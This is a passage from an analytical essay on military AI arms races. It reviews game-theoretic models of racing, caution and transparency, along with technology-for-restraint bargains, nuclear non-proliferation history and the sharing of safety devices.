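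Scharre thought the competition could still be harmful, mainly because of the security dilemma and in particular the speed of decisions. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, had asked what the United States should do if its rivals let machines make decisions faster than humans could, even if the decisions were bad. If C's ships have ten seconds to react to a swarm, C can ask an officer to approve each shot. If the alliance's next swarm leaves them two seconds, C may hand the decision to a computer, and the alliance may then do the same to protect its own ships. Neither side has to spend much more for this to happen, so A3's claim about danger would be true even though its claim about pace was false.

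### Response or parallel modernisation

China and Russia were both pursuing military AI before the newer allied projects began. In July 2017, four years before AUKUS, China's State Council published a national AI plan that included using AI in military command, war-gaming and weapons. The plan said that the major developed countries were treating AI as a matter of national strategy, so China was reacting to foreign progress in general. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of using new technology to pursue absolute military superiority. Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Russia adopted a national AI strategy two years later.

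This early start suggests parallel modernisation, or a response to American power, more than a response to pooling, though it does not rule out that pooling later sped up work in China or Russia. In December 2021, three months after the AUKUS announcement, China submitted a paper on military AI to a UN arms-control forum, urging states not to use the technology to seek absolute military advantage. That paper, like the foreign ministry's complaints about AUKUS, is poor evidence of what Chinese engineers are building.

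The allies' national programmes make it even harder to isolate the effect of their cooperation. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", which Peter Quaranto describes in an article that year for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. A Chinese planner worried about American AI would have enough reason to respond to that strategy even if Australia and Britain were not working with America.

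*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* judges that smaller wars are also likely to speed up competition in military AI, because they show which systems work and spread them to other countries. It points out that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge of this kind. A rival can respond to one partnership by forming another, and budget figures would miss that response. The paper does not estimate how much smaller wars speed up competition.

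The war in Ukraine is the clearest example of action and reaction in military AI and drones. Russia kept changing its Iranian-designed drones to defeat particular Ukrainian defences, and Ukraine changed its defences in reply. But both countries were losing people and equipment every day, so they had far more reason to hurry than China has when three allied navies test an algorithm.

A similar match between measure and countermeasure would be good evidence that China was responding to AUKUS. China could respond to the partners' submarine-detection algorithms with quieter engines, or with decoys whose sound an AI model would misclassify as a submarine's. A rise in Chinese spending on AI for logistics would be much weaker evidence.

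Even when a rival's countermeasure closely matches an alliance's advance, its spending on that countermeasure should be compared with its other military spending before the increase is attributed to the alliance. Suppose growth in China's spending on hiding its submarines rose from 8 to 20 per cent a year after the AUKUS trials. If growth in its spending on other military technology rose from 8 to 15 per cent at the same time, 7 of the 12 extra percentage points probably have a wider cause, such as a larger defence budget. At most, the other 5 are a response to the allies' work on submarines, and some of those might be a response to American submarine-hunting that would have happened without AUKUS. Both sides keep most of this work secret, so outsiders may see the countermeasure only when it enters service, years after China decided to build it.

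## Speed, caution and information in technology races

In Richardson's model, building arms costs money but does no harm by itself. But a new weapon can cause a disaster before anyone uses it against an enemy. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the example of a Soviet biological weapons laboratory whose anthrax killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Fears about military AI include makers losing control of a system, and automated forces turning a crisis into a nuclear war before leaders can step in.

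If a disaster would hurt both sides, rivals have a shared reason to be careful. This supports premise R1, that rivals prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. But a race could still push them into risks that neither would take alone, which is part of the danger described in A3. Most models of this problem are about very powerful AI. They fit ordinary military software less well, because a fault in a program for ordering spare parts, for example, mainly hurts the army that bought it.

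### More teams and more knowledge

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses its level of care. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care equals the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI fails, everyone suffers.

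Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, a team can choose any level of care from 0 to 1, and each team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. If every team makes its best choice given what the others do, the chance of disaster is:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 33% | 50% |
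| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 61% |

A team's caution matters only if that team wins, and a team with more rivals is less likely to win. In the first row, a small cut in caution raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, regardless of the number of teams. Teams with more rivals therefore have less reason to be cautious.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities also makes this race more dangerous. If two teams know nothing about either's capability, one that cuts its care from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent. But a win then carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, so the cut isn't worth making. A team that knows it is weak realises it is unlikely to win without taking risks. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as it can while staying ahead of a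 runner-up that takes none.

Adding a team to a race can lower the risk. If capability runs from 0 to 10 and each team knows only its own, adding a third team lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent, because the winner is then more likely to be capable enough to take full care and still win.

In this model, pooling also lowers risk by reducing the number of racers, an effect the acceleration argument leaves out. If A and B merge their projects, they and C become two racers instead of three, and risk is lower with two in every row of the table. The table doesn't account for the possibility that the merged team is also more capable than either partner was.

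The weakest assumption is that the highest score always wins, even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues object that this requires states to understand the research process perfectly.

### Decisive races and known gaps

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this model but add luck. In their version, two states each have a fixed capability and choose how careful to be. If the first state's score exceeds the second's by *d*, the first state wins with probability 1/[1 + exp(−*md*)]. Decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 10, and 99 per cent if *m* is 50.

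More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. If the states don't know each other's capabilities, the risk rises with decisiveness whenever it is above zero. If they do know, the risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one decided almost entirely by luck, but in the simulations it falls slightly once decisiveness (*m*) passes about 20.

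Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of work would help. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and they worked faster and in secret. They later went ahead with the first test after calculating that it was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, although the physicist Edward Teller and others still worried that it might.

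Learning a rival's capability can make a state more or less careful, depending on the size of the gap between them. As in Koubi's model of research effort, states compete less when they are far apart, so those that discover a large gap take more care. Those that discover they are close take less care in order to get ahead. In one set of simulations with very hostile states, making capabilities public reduces the risk when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and increases it when *m* is higher. When *m* is about 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

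This complicates the case for transparency measures. Disclosure may calm a race in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, but make a race more dangerous near its end. Research that improves an existing technology also tends to be more decisive. By this reasoning, rivals could more safely compare their early work on drone swarms than their nearly finished target-recognition systems.

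Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four Cold War cases. In one, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviets had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its true capabilities.

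This is doubtful, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, long after it knew the truth. Existing factories and budgets may explain some of this, but accurate information wasn't enough to stop the build-up.

The space race fits the model better. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, made the American satellite programme a priority. The United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. By contrast, South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's model, so they are a weak test of it.

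In the basic model, only the winner's caution affects the risk of disaster, but a state that loses the race may still test its own faulty system. If both states' caution matters equally, each gets only part of the benefit of being careful, so each takes less care. In the two-team example where neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, this raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50 per cent. Hostility also matters, but mainly when losing would do serious harm. Even bitter rivals have little reason to take great risks over the next fighter jet, because coming second would barely affect their security.

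The model's main weakness is that each state chooses its level of care only once. A state can't start out careful and speed up if it sees its rival racing, so information about the rival can't help enforce restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could do more good in a race that unfolds over time.

### When a laggard gambles

A state that is behind may deploy a technology before it knows how to use it safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a leader and a laggard that can either deploy a risky technology or wait until they have learned to reduce its risks. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it is willing to deploy an unsafe version. In that case, the shared risk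 falls if the laggard catches up.

Transparency could therefore backfire even when the gap is not small. Suppose C learns that the alliance's drones are two years ahead of its own. If relations are tolerable, C may accept the gap and keep testing. If C expects an attack once the alliance's drones are in service, it may send its own drones to sea early and let them choose targets with software it doesn't trust.

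*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows that making a technology safer does not always reduce the danger. Suppose a state refuses to use an autonomous weapon with a 10 per cent chance of starting an accidental war, but would use one with a 4 per cent chance. Research that cuts the chance to 4 per cent then leads the state to use the weapon, which raises the actual risk from zero to 4 per cent. This effect, called risk compensation, is most likely when states are holding back the riskiest technologies. If they would deploy the weapon anyway, the same research reduces the risk.

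As Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, the model assumes that everyone knows how capable each state is. This assumption is the model's weakest point when applied to military AI, because a state that is behind but believes it is level may behave quite differently from one that knows it is behind.

### Racing, or keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which developers can respond to each other as it goes on. The developers are two firms that care only about profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up.

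At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (stopped) to 1 (racing) and can see how capable the other has become. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1, and sets a rising safety threshold. While the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. If the firms stop, the risk remains until the threshold catches up with the AI.

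A firm's profit rises by a proportion α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller proportion β for each unit of its rival's. If both firms advance one unit, each firm's profit grows by α − β.

In the simplest case, the hazard, or yearly rate of disaster, is always λ when the AI is above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold. They can both race, or they can both pace, which means advancing at speed *g* and never going above the threshold. If the firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, each can expect total profits, measured in years of current profit, of:

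- if both pace: 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)]
- if both race: 1/[*r* + λ − (α − β)]

Firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here λ is the risk they avoid by slowing down together, and (1 − *g*)(α − β) is the growth they give up. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, the threshold for λ is 2 per cent a year.

That is also the lowest hazard at which pacing can be an equilibrium. Below it, a firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Above it, the firms can sustain pacing if each is committed to racing forever once either one speeds up.

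Mutual racing remains an equilibrium above 2 per cent, however, until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. A firm that slows down alone gives up more than one that slows down together with its rival, because the rival keeps gaining on it. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the threshold is 5 per cent. The table uses these values and a discount rate of 12 per cent.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium | Longest secrecy that allows pacing |
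|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.1 | 10 | Racing | None |
| 2.5% | 9.5 | 10 | Racing or pacing | 1.8 years |
| 4% | 8.3 | 10 | Racing or pacing | 10.2 years |
| 6% | 7.1 | 10 | Pacing | Any length |

R1 is false in the first row because both firms would rather race. It is true in the second and third rows, but the firms may race anyway because each expects the other to. A firm that slows down while its rival races may lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down but its rival keeps racing, so the leader races once the rival catches up. The leader ends up only about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

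In a purely military rivalry, unlike this commercial one, C's gain in capability could hurt A almost as much as an equal gain by A would help it. α and β would then be nearly equal, and advancing together would bring almost no benefit. The lower cutoff would be close to zero, so R1 would hold at almost any hazard. But the upper cutoff depends only on *g* and α and would stay at 5 per cent, so the two countries could keep racing at a hazard of 4 per cent a year for almost no benefit. Civilian uses of AI raise the lower cutoff, because both countries can gain from them at once.

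Suppose the hazard is 4 per cent and two developers are level and already past the safety threshold. By the same formulas, they will stop and wait if safety can catch up within about 3.7 years; otherwise they do better to keep racing. A leader far enough above the threshold also keeps racing. An agreement might therefore be easier to keep if the rivals make it before they have gone far beyond what they know how to control.

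Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the developers give up less by keeping to the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall from 2 and 5 per cent to 1 and 2.5 per cent, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 3 per cent. But if the hazard instead starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

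### Progress that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep each new system secret until they deploy it after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. If *g* is 0.5, three years of secret racing produce a lead of 1.5 units, which the rival can never close if both race from then on.

The last column of the table shows how long cheating can go undetected before pacing breaks down. At a hazard of 2.5 per cent, the firms can sustain pacing if each detects the other's cheating within 1.8 years. If detection takes three years, each gains by cheating, so the agreement fails even though both would prefer to keep it. At 1 per cent, openness would not help, because both prefer to race. At 6 per cent, even long secrecy does no harm, because the danger alone deters cheating. Transparency therefore matters most when the hazard is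 moderate.

This is compatible with the finding that openness can make a decisive race more dangerous, because the two models concern different uses of information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states learn how close the contest is but can't respond to each other's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's, each firm checks whether the other is still going slowly and speeds up if it isn't. A state that reveals a nearly finished weapon without any agreement may only encourage its rival to hurry, but it could make an existing agreement more stable by letting its rival see that it hasn't begun the next stage.

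Secrecy also slows research. People often argue that rivals in an AI race won't share their findings about safety. Brian Tomasik replies in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) that they won't share their findings about capability either, and that the net effect on safety is therefore unclear.

If AI capability advances by 1 unit a year and safety by 0.5, the gap between them grows by 0.5 a year. If secrecy slows both by 10 per cent, the gap grows by 0.45 a year. In this example, secrecy widens the gap faster than openness only if it slows safety by more than twice the percentage by which it slows capability. That might happen, because racing also takes time and money away from safety research, as Rendall and colleagues argue. But Tomasik is right that secrecy between rivals has benefits as well as drawbacks.

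When the model is applied to states, its weakest assumption is that both players know where the safety threshold is. American and Chinese generals may disagree about whether a drone swarm is safe to use, and each may think the other's doubts are a trick. Two other assumptions are probably too pessimistic. In the model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster, whereas governments also care about their citizens' lives. Safety also advances at a fixed speed in the model, whereas governments could fund more research.

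### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People disagree about whether the race to advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always a state's best choice, or a trust dilemma, in which racing is best only if the rival races too. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that it could be either.

In one model, two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated programme to build AI that can do most of the work humans do. One of them is sure to build it first and receive *A*, while the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful one has a chance *x*, below 0.5, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a trust dilemma if it is less than *c*.

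For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25. If both countries are careful, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 80 − *c*. If *c* is 10, it does better by accelerating, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, it does worse, so mutual caution is stable. Because *x* can't be below zero, the race can't be a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost *c* is more than half the advantage of being first.

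Katzke and Futerman, who favour the trust dilemma, in effect argue that a large *A* − *B* brings a large *c*. An AI that could defeat any army would be just as dangerous if its makers lost control of it. A rival that expected to be defenceless against it might also attack before it was finished. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to race because the winner would dominate the world. It is weaker for a system that offers a useful but limited advantage, such as better submarine detection. In that case the prize and the shared danger are both smaller, and they could be in any proportion to each other.

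Even a state that fears disaster may race if it doubts its rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections persuaded it that the chance of China building one was only 5 per cent, it would do better to hold back, even without being certain about China. This supports their claim that verification needn't be perfect.

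The RAND model probably makes racing look too attractive because it keeps *c* the same when a second country accelerates, so the second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this. In the example, if a second racer added more than 20 to the cost, a country would do better to stay careful even when its rival was racing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, Root (2026) lets shared risks accumulate and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation.

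Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with a fixed chance of success in each. Caution can be stable even when the final prize alone would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, if careful work brings greater benefits along the way. With *c* at 10 and a 10 per cent chance of success per round, mutual caution must give each country about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. With a 50 per cent chance, it must give 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when both countries expect the race to end soon.

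Roussel and colleagues compare how bad a catastrophe would be with how good a safe win would be. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If two equally capable states each see a rival's victory as a total loss, and a small lead matters a lot, the paper's formulas imply that both race when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each would stop even if the other raced. People may therefore disagree about which game states are playing only because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

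The two states may also have different incentives. If one has a large enough lead, the leader may do best to pause and the laggard to race. With a lead of 0.2 in the same example, this happens when a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader expects to win anyway and mostly fears an accident, while the laggard sees racing as its only chance to win. Neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the trust dilemma describes this case. Reassuring the laggard that the leader has paused would not help, because the laggard would race anyway.

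Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public words and actions. But they warn that it might start if it believed a race was under way, as a state in a trust dilemma would. American leaders who announce a race to win support for their own programmes could therefore help cause one. These leaders could also be right that China is already racing, since a secret programme would leave few public signs.

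## Sharing technology with a rival in return for restraint

The leader in a race can try to make it worthwhile for a rival to stay out. Stafford and Trager model how a leader could do this by sharing technology in return for restraint. Their paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and no journal version seems to have followed.

### What the deal changes

In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. In each round a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery at the frontier could be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, but neither state knows how far away it is. The state that makes this breakthrough gains in every later round, and its rival loses. Ordinary discoveries also bring a benefit, which a state keeps in full if only it has the discovery and splits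 with its rival if both have it.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps transformative AI for itself. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard does any research, both resume racing permanently.

The leader is then certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's accidents, because it receives only what the leader has already tried.

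The deal hardly slows progress at the frontier. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each round, and each frontier discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the transformative one. If the laggard starts two discoveries behind, transformative AI takes 23.5 rounds on average to arrive in a race and 25 under the deal. The difference is small because the leader works at full speed either way, and a laggard that far behind seldom makes a frontier discovery. But the deal reduces accidents by 47 per cent, because only one state is experimenting. It would therefore suit a government worried about accidents much better than one that wanted more time before transformative AI arrived.

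### Neither too close nor too far behind

For the same example, the next table shows how much each state gains by keeping the deal instead of breaking it, in units of the cost of one round of research.

| Discoveries the laggard is behind | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 | Laggard races |
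| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | Leader stops sharing |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to stop competing in exchange for technology. One that is three behind would accept that deal, but the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

States trade technology for restraint only when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If the discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out of the race without a deal. If they are worth a great deal, no gap between leader and laggard leads to a deal, because each state wants the discoveries for itself. A leader may also share technology with a very distant laggard if the laggard's accidents would do enough damage.

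Making defeat in the race more harmful can make a deal possible. In the example, the loser's payoff falls by 4 in every later round. If it fell by only 1, the leader would refuse to share, however large or small its lead, because it would have little to fear from a race.

The deal in the table fails if the gap is one discovery larger or smaller. Real governments have no agreed way to count discoveries, and each would have reasons to misstate its progress. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. This would avoid the counting, but the two sides would still have to agree on the date.

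### Why not just pay?

The leader could offer money instead. But then the gap would widen with every discovery, and the laggard's threat to race would fade.

Suppose a leader pays a laggard not to race, but a laggard five discoveries behind would quit even without payment. The leader would then stop paying once the gap reached five. A laggard four behind can see that the next discovery will end the payments, so it does better to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and won't pay at four. The same reasoning applies at three, at two, and back to the start, so the two never make a deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

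Paying the laggard for restraint can work when discoveries are rare, because even the last period of payments then lasts long enough to keep the laggard content. Sharing technology works better than payment when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off.

The leader could also let the laggard use a system over a network without revealing how it works. The leader might prefer this because it could switch the service off, but that power would worry the laggard. Like money, this access would not add to the laggard's own knowledge.

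### Cheating that nobody sees

The restraint argument assumes that each side can tell whether the other complies (premise R2). Stafford and Trager find that a sharing deal can sometimes last without this ability.

In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. It has to pay for that research, and it can't make much use of a secret discovery without revealing that it has one. An accident would also reveal the research. The laggard already receives the leader's older discoveries for free, so secret research isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is many rounds away, or if accidents are likely or damaging.

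In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may end it. If the leader has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each round and owes one every three rounds, it will find nothing in about 22 per cent of those intervals. It may eventually have nothing left to give, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

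In each version, only one side hides its actions, whereas two military laboratories would both hide theirs. Stafford and Trager themselves think states would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

### When the help goes into weapons

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for technological leaders to be more wary of sharing. In its model, a leading country and a lagging one each divide their workers between making arms and making consumer goods. Each country consumes its own goods in peacetime, but in a conflict the two contest all the goods, and each gets a share equal to its share of the arms. Better dual-use technology makes a country's workers more productive at both jobs.

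Let *L* and *F* be the total amounts that the leader and the laggard could each produce, and let *s* be the chance of peace. Each country makes (1 − *s*)(*L* + *F*)/4 of arms, unless the laggard cannot produce that much. Raising *F* makes both countries arm more because there is more to fight over. A very backward laggard can gain more by seizing the leader's goods than by making its own, so it puts everything it has into arms, including whatever extra it can produce with a little help.

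In the following table, *L* is 100 and there is an even chance of peace.

| Laggard's productive capacity | Leader's arms | Laggard's arms | Leader's expected consumption | Laggard's expected consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.4 | 4 | 77.2 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 10 | 68.1 | 18.5 |
| 50 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 68.8 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 |

The laggard always wants the technology, but the leader gains from sharing it only if the laggard starts above a technology level of about 5. If the laggard starts at 10, the leader gains by bringing it all the way to 100, because the leader's own consumption rises from 68.1 to 75. If the laggard starts at 4, the leader would lose by helping and so refuses. The threshold rises to 12.5 if conflict is certain, and to 26 if the laggard can also absorb only enough technology to reach half the leader's level. Camacho and colleagues call this a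 low-technology trap, because leaders refuse to help the countries that are furthest behind and worst at using new technology.

Even when both countries welcome a transfer, it can more than double their combined arms, which rise from 23.5 to 50 when the laggard's capacity goes from 10 to 100. Most of this growth comes from the laggard becoming richer. The share of the two countries' combined capacity that goes to arms rises only from 21 to 25 per cent.

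Sharing technology that is useful only for civilian goods, by contrast, leads the laggard to arm less and the leader to arm more, so the leader is happy to offer it but the laggard may turn it down. A leader that could separate civilian AI from military AI would therefore have little to fear from sharing the civilian part.

### What the patents show

Camacho and colleagues tested when technology flows from leaders to laggards by counting the patents that inventors in one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018. They used sanctions as a sign of possible conflict and treated the half of countries with the most patents as leaders.

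Sanctions alone made no statistically significant difference to the number of patents flowing to laggards. But where sanctions were in force between a leader and a laggard, doubling the patent gap between them was associated with about 6 per cent fewer patents flowing to the laggard. Doubling the laggard's own patents, a rough measure of its ability to absorb technology, was associated with about 17 per cent more. Both results fit the theory, although the second was not statistically significant when the paper compared only the top and bottom quarters of countries.

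This is only indirect evidence about military technology, because the patents cover every kind of invention and companies usually decide where to file them. The test also leaves out military spending, so it can't show whether countries arm more after a transfer.

Companies may hold back from sharing technology for reasons unrelated to arms. Lam and Santacreu (2025), in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, found that payments for the use of technology are more sensitive to political distance between countries than trade in goods is, especially where intellectual property protection is weak. They argue that this is because political risk makes a foreign licensee more likely to break its contract.

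### Where the two models part

In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard gives something in return for the technology and loses future deliveries if it cheats. Camacho and colleagues model a single transfer for which the laggard promises nothing, so their results describe the effects of unconditional sharing rather than of a bargain.

The models also differ on what the laggard can do with the help. In Stafford and Trager's model, each shared discovery brings the laggard closer to transformative AI, so it can still threaten to race, but the leader stays the same distance ahead. The model doesn't include arms, so the laggard can't turn the help into weapons. In Camacho and colleagues' main model, the laggard can turn the help into weapons at once, because a single technology serves both purposes.

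In both models, a leader may refuse a deal with a distant laggard, but for nearly opposite reasons: in one, the laggard is too weak to be worth buying off, and in the other, its weakness protects the leader. The models differ more on close rivals. In Camacho and colleagues' model, the leader is usually willing to help a country that has almost caught up, while in Stafford and Trager's, the laggard may refuse any deal at that point because it hopes to win. If China is only a step behind the United States in some military use of AI, Stafford and Trager's model gives less reason to expect a deal.

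### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best real test of such a bargain. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It included nothing about sharing technology. Countries without the bomb, some of which were close to being able to build one, objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The superpowers revised the draft starting in 1967, and the final version, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, promised "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology.

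Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history, because the superpowers made concessions to countries that were close to a bomb but not too close. But the treaty also covered many countries that were far from having one, and the model can explain help for them only if their accidents or civil programmes mattered enough to the leaders. According to *At What Cost Perfection?*, countries without nuclear weapons wanted civil technology and also wanted the five nuclear powers to disarm, starting with steps such as a test ban.

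The historian Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, doubts that the treaty was a technology bargain. The United States had not committed itself to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and it was willing to help some countries that did not join. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, most of the main suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of this help persuaded some countries to join.

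Several studies have found that the help itself increased the risk of nuclear proliferation. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving civil nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, Fuhrmann's later book examines cases such as American aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq from 1975 to 1981. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studied technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the most widely available kind. Stafford and Trager list this study with Fuhrmann's as evidence that civil help makes weapons programmes more likely.

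A country that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, so the desire for weapons may explain part of this link. Hymans (2011) goes further, using the case of Yugoslavia to argue that civil cooperation may often hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. For example, scientists trained abroad might not return, or might prefer a well-funded civil laboratory to a secret military one.

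*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* gives another explanation for why so few civil programmes have led to a bomb. Officials feared this outcome from the start, and the policies they adopted in response largely prevented it. If this is right, civil nuclear help was safe partly because of those policies.

The help could have increased the risk of weapons programmes even if the bargain as a whole reduced it. Fuhrmann also found that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. For example, imagine 4 per cent of countries would start one with neither the treaty nor help, help alone raises this to 6 per cent, and membership halves the rate with or without help. Members would then start programmes at a rate of 3 per cent with help and 2 per cent without it. The bargain would still have reduced the rate from 4 to 3 per cent, provided that these countries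 would not have joined without the help.

Civilian AI would be harder to separate from military AI in this way. A country with a power reactor needs special plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium for a bomb, and suppliers can refuse to sell those plants and inspectors can visit them. But a laboratory that receives civilian software for recognising fishing boats could retrain it on pictures of warships without building anything new. Camacho and colleagues' assumption that a single technology has both uses therefore seems more accurate for AI than for nuclear energy.

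### Sharing only the safety

A leading state might avoid this problem by sharing only technology that prevents accidents. The closest nuclear precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the right code from setting off a weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, and in 1962 an American defence official described them in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them. A rival could then build its own version without seeing the inside of an American warhead.

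Sharing the locks themselves proved harder. The United States declined to give them to China in the 1990s. After 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not supply the locks. American officials worried about revealing warhead secrets, and Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden off switch.

The equivalent for military AI might be a rule that a drone shuts off its weapon if it loses contact for an hour, or a design in which a separate circuit can block firing regardless of the main program's output. A state could also publish descriptions of its own accidents and near misses, as long as they didn't reveal how to fool its systems. None of this would help a rival hit more targets, and the shut-off rule would make it hit slightly fewer.

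Better accuracy also makes weapons safer, but it adds capability. Suppose 20 of every 100 shots by C's drones hit the wrong thing, and A shares a method that cuts this to 10. The drones make half as many mistakes, but they also hit 90 real targets instead of 80. Test data are a difficult case for the same reason, because the owner of a recognition program can use pictures that confuse it to fix its faults, but an enemy can copy those pictures to fool it.

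Even a pure safety device could increase the danger if it made a state willing to field a weapon it would otherwise have kept in storage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes this effect, known as risk compensation. The leader should therefore be more willing to share a lock for drones its rival already flies than one that would make the rival comfortable fielding a new type.

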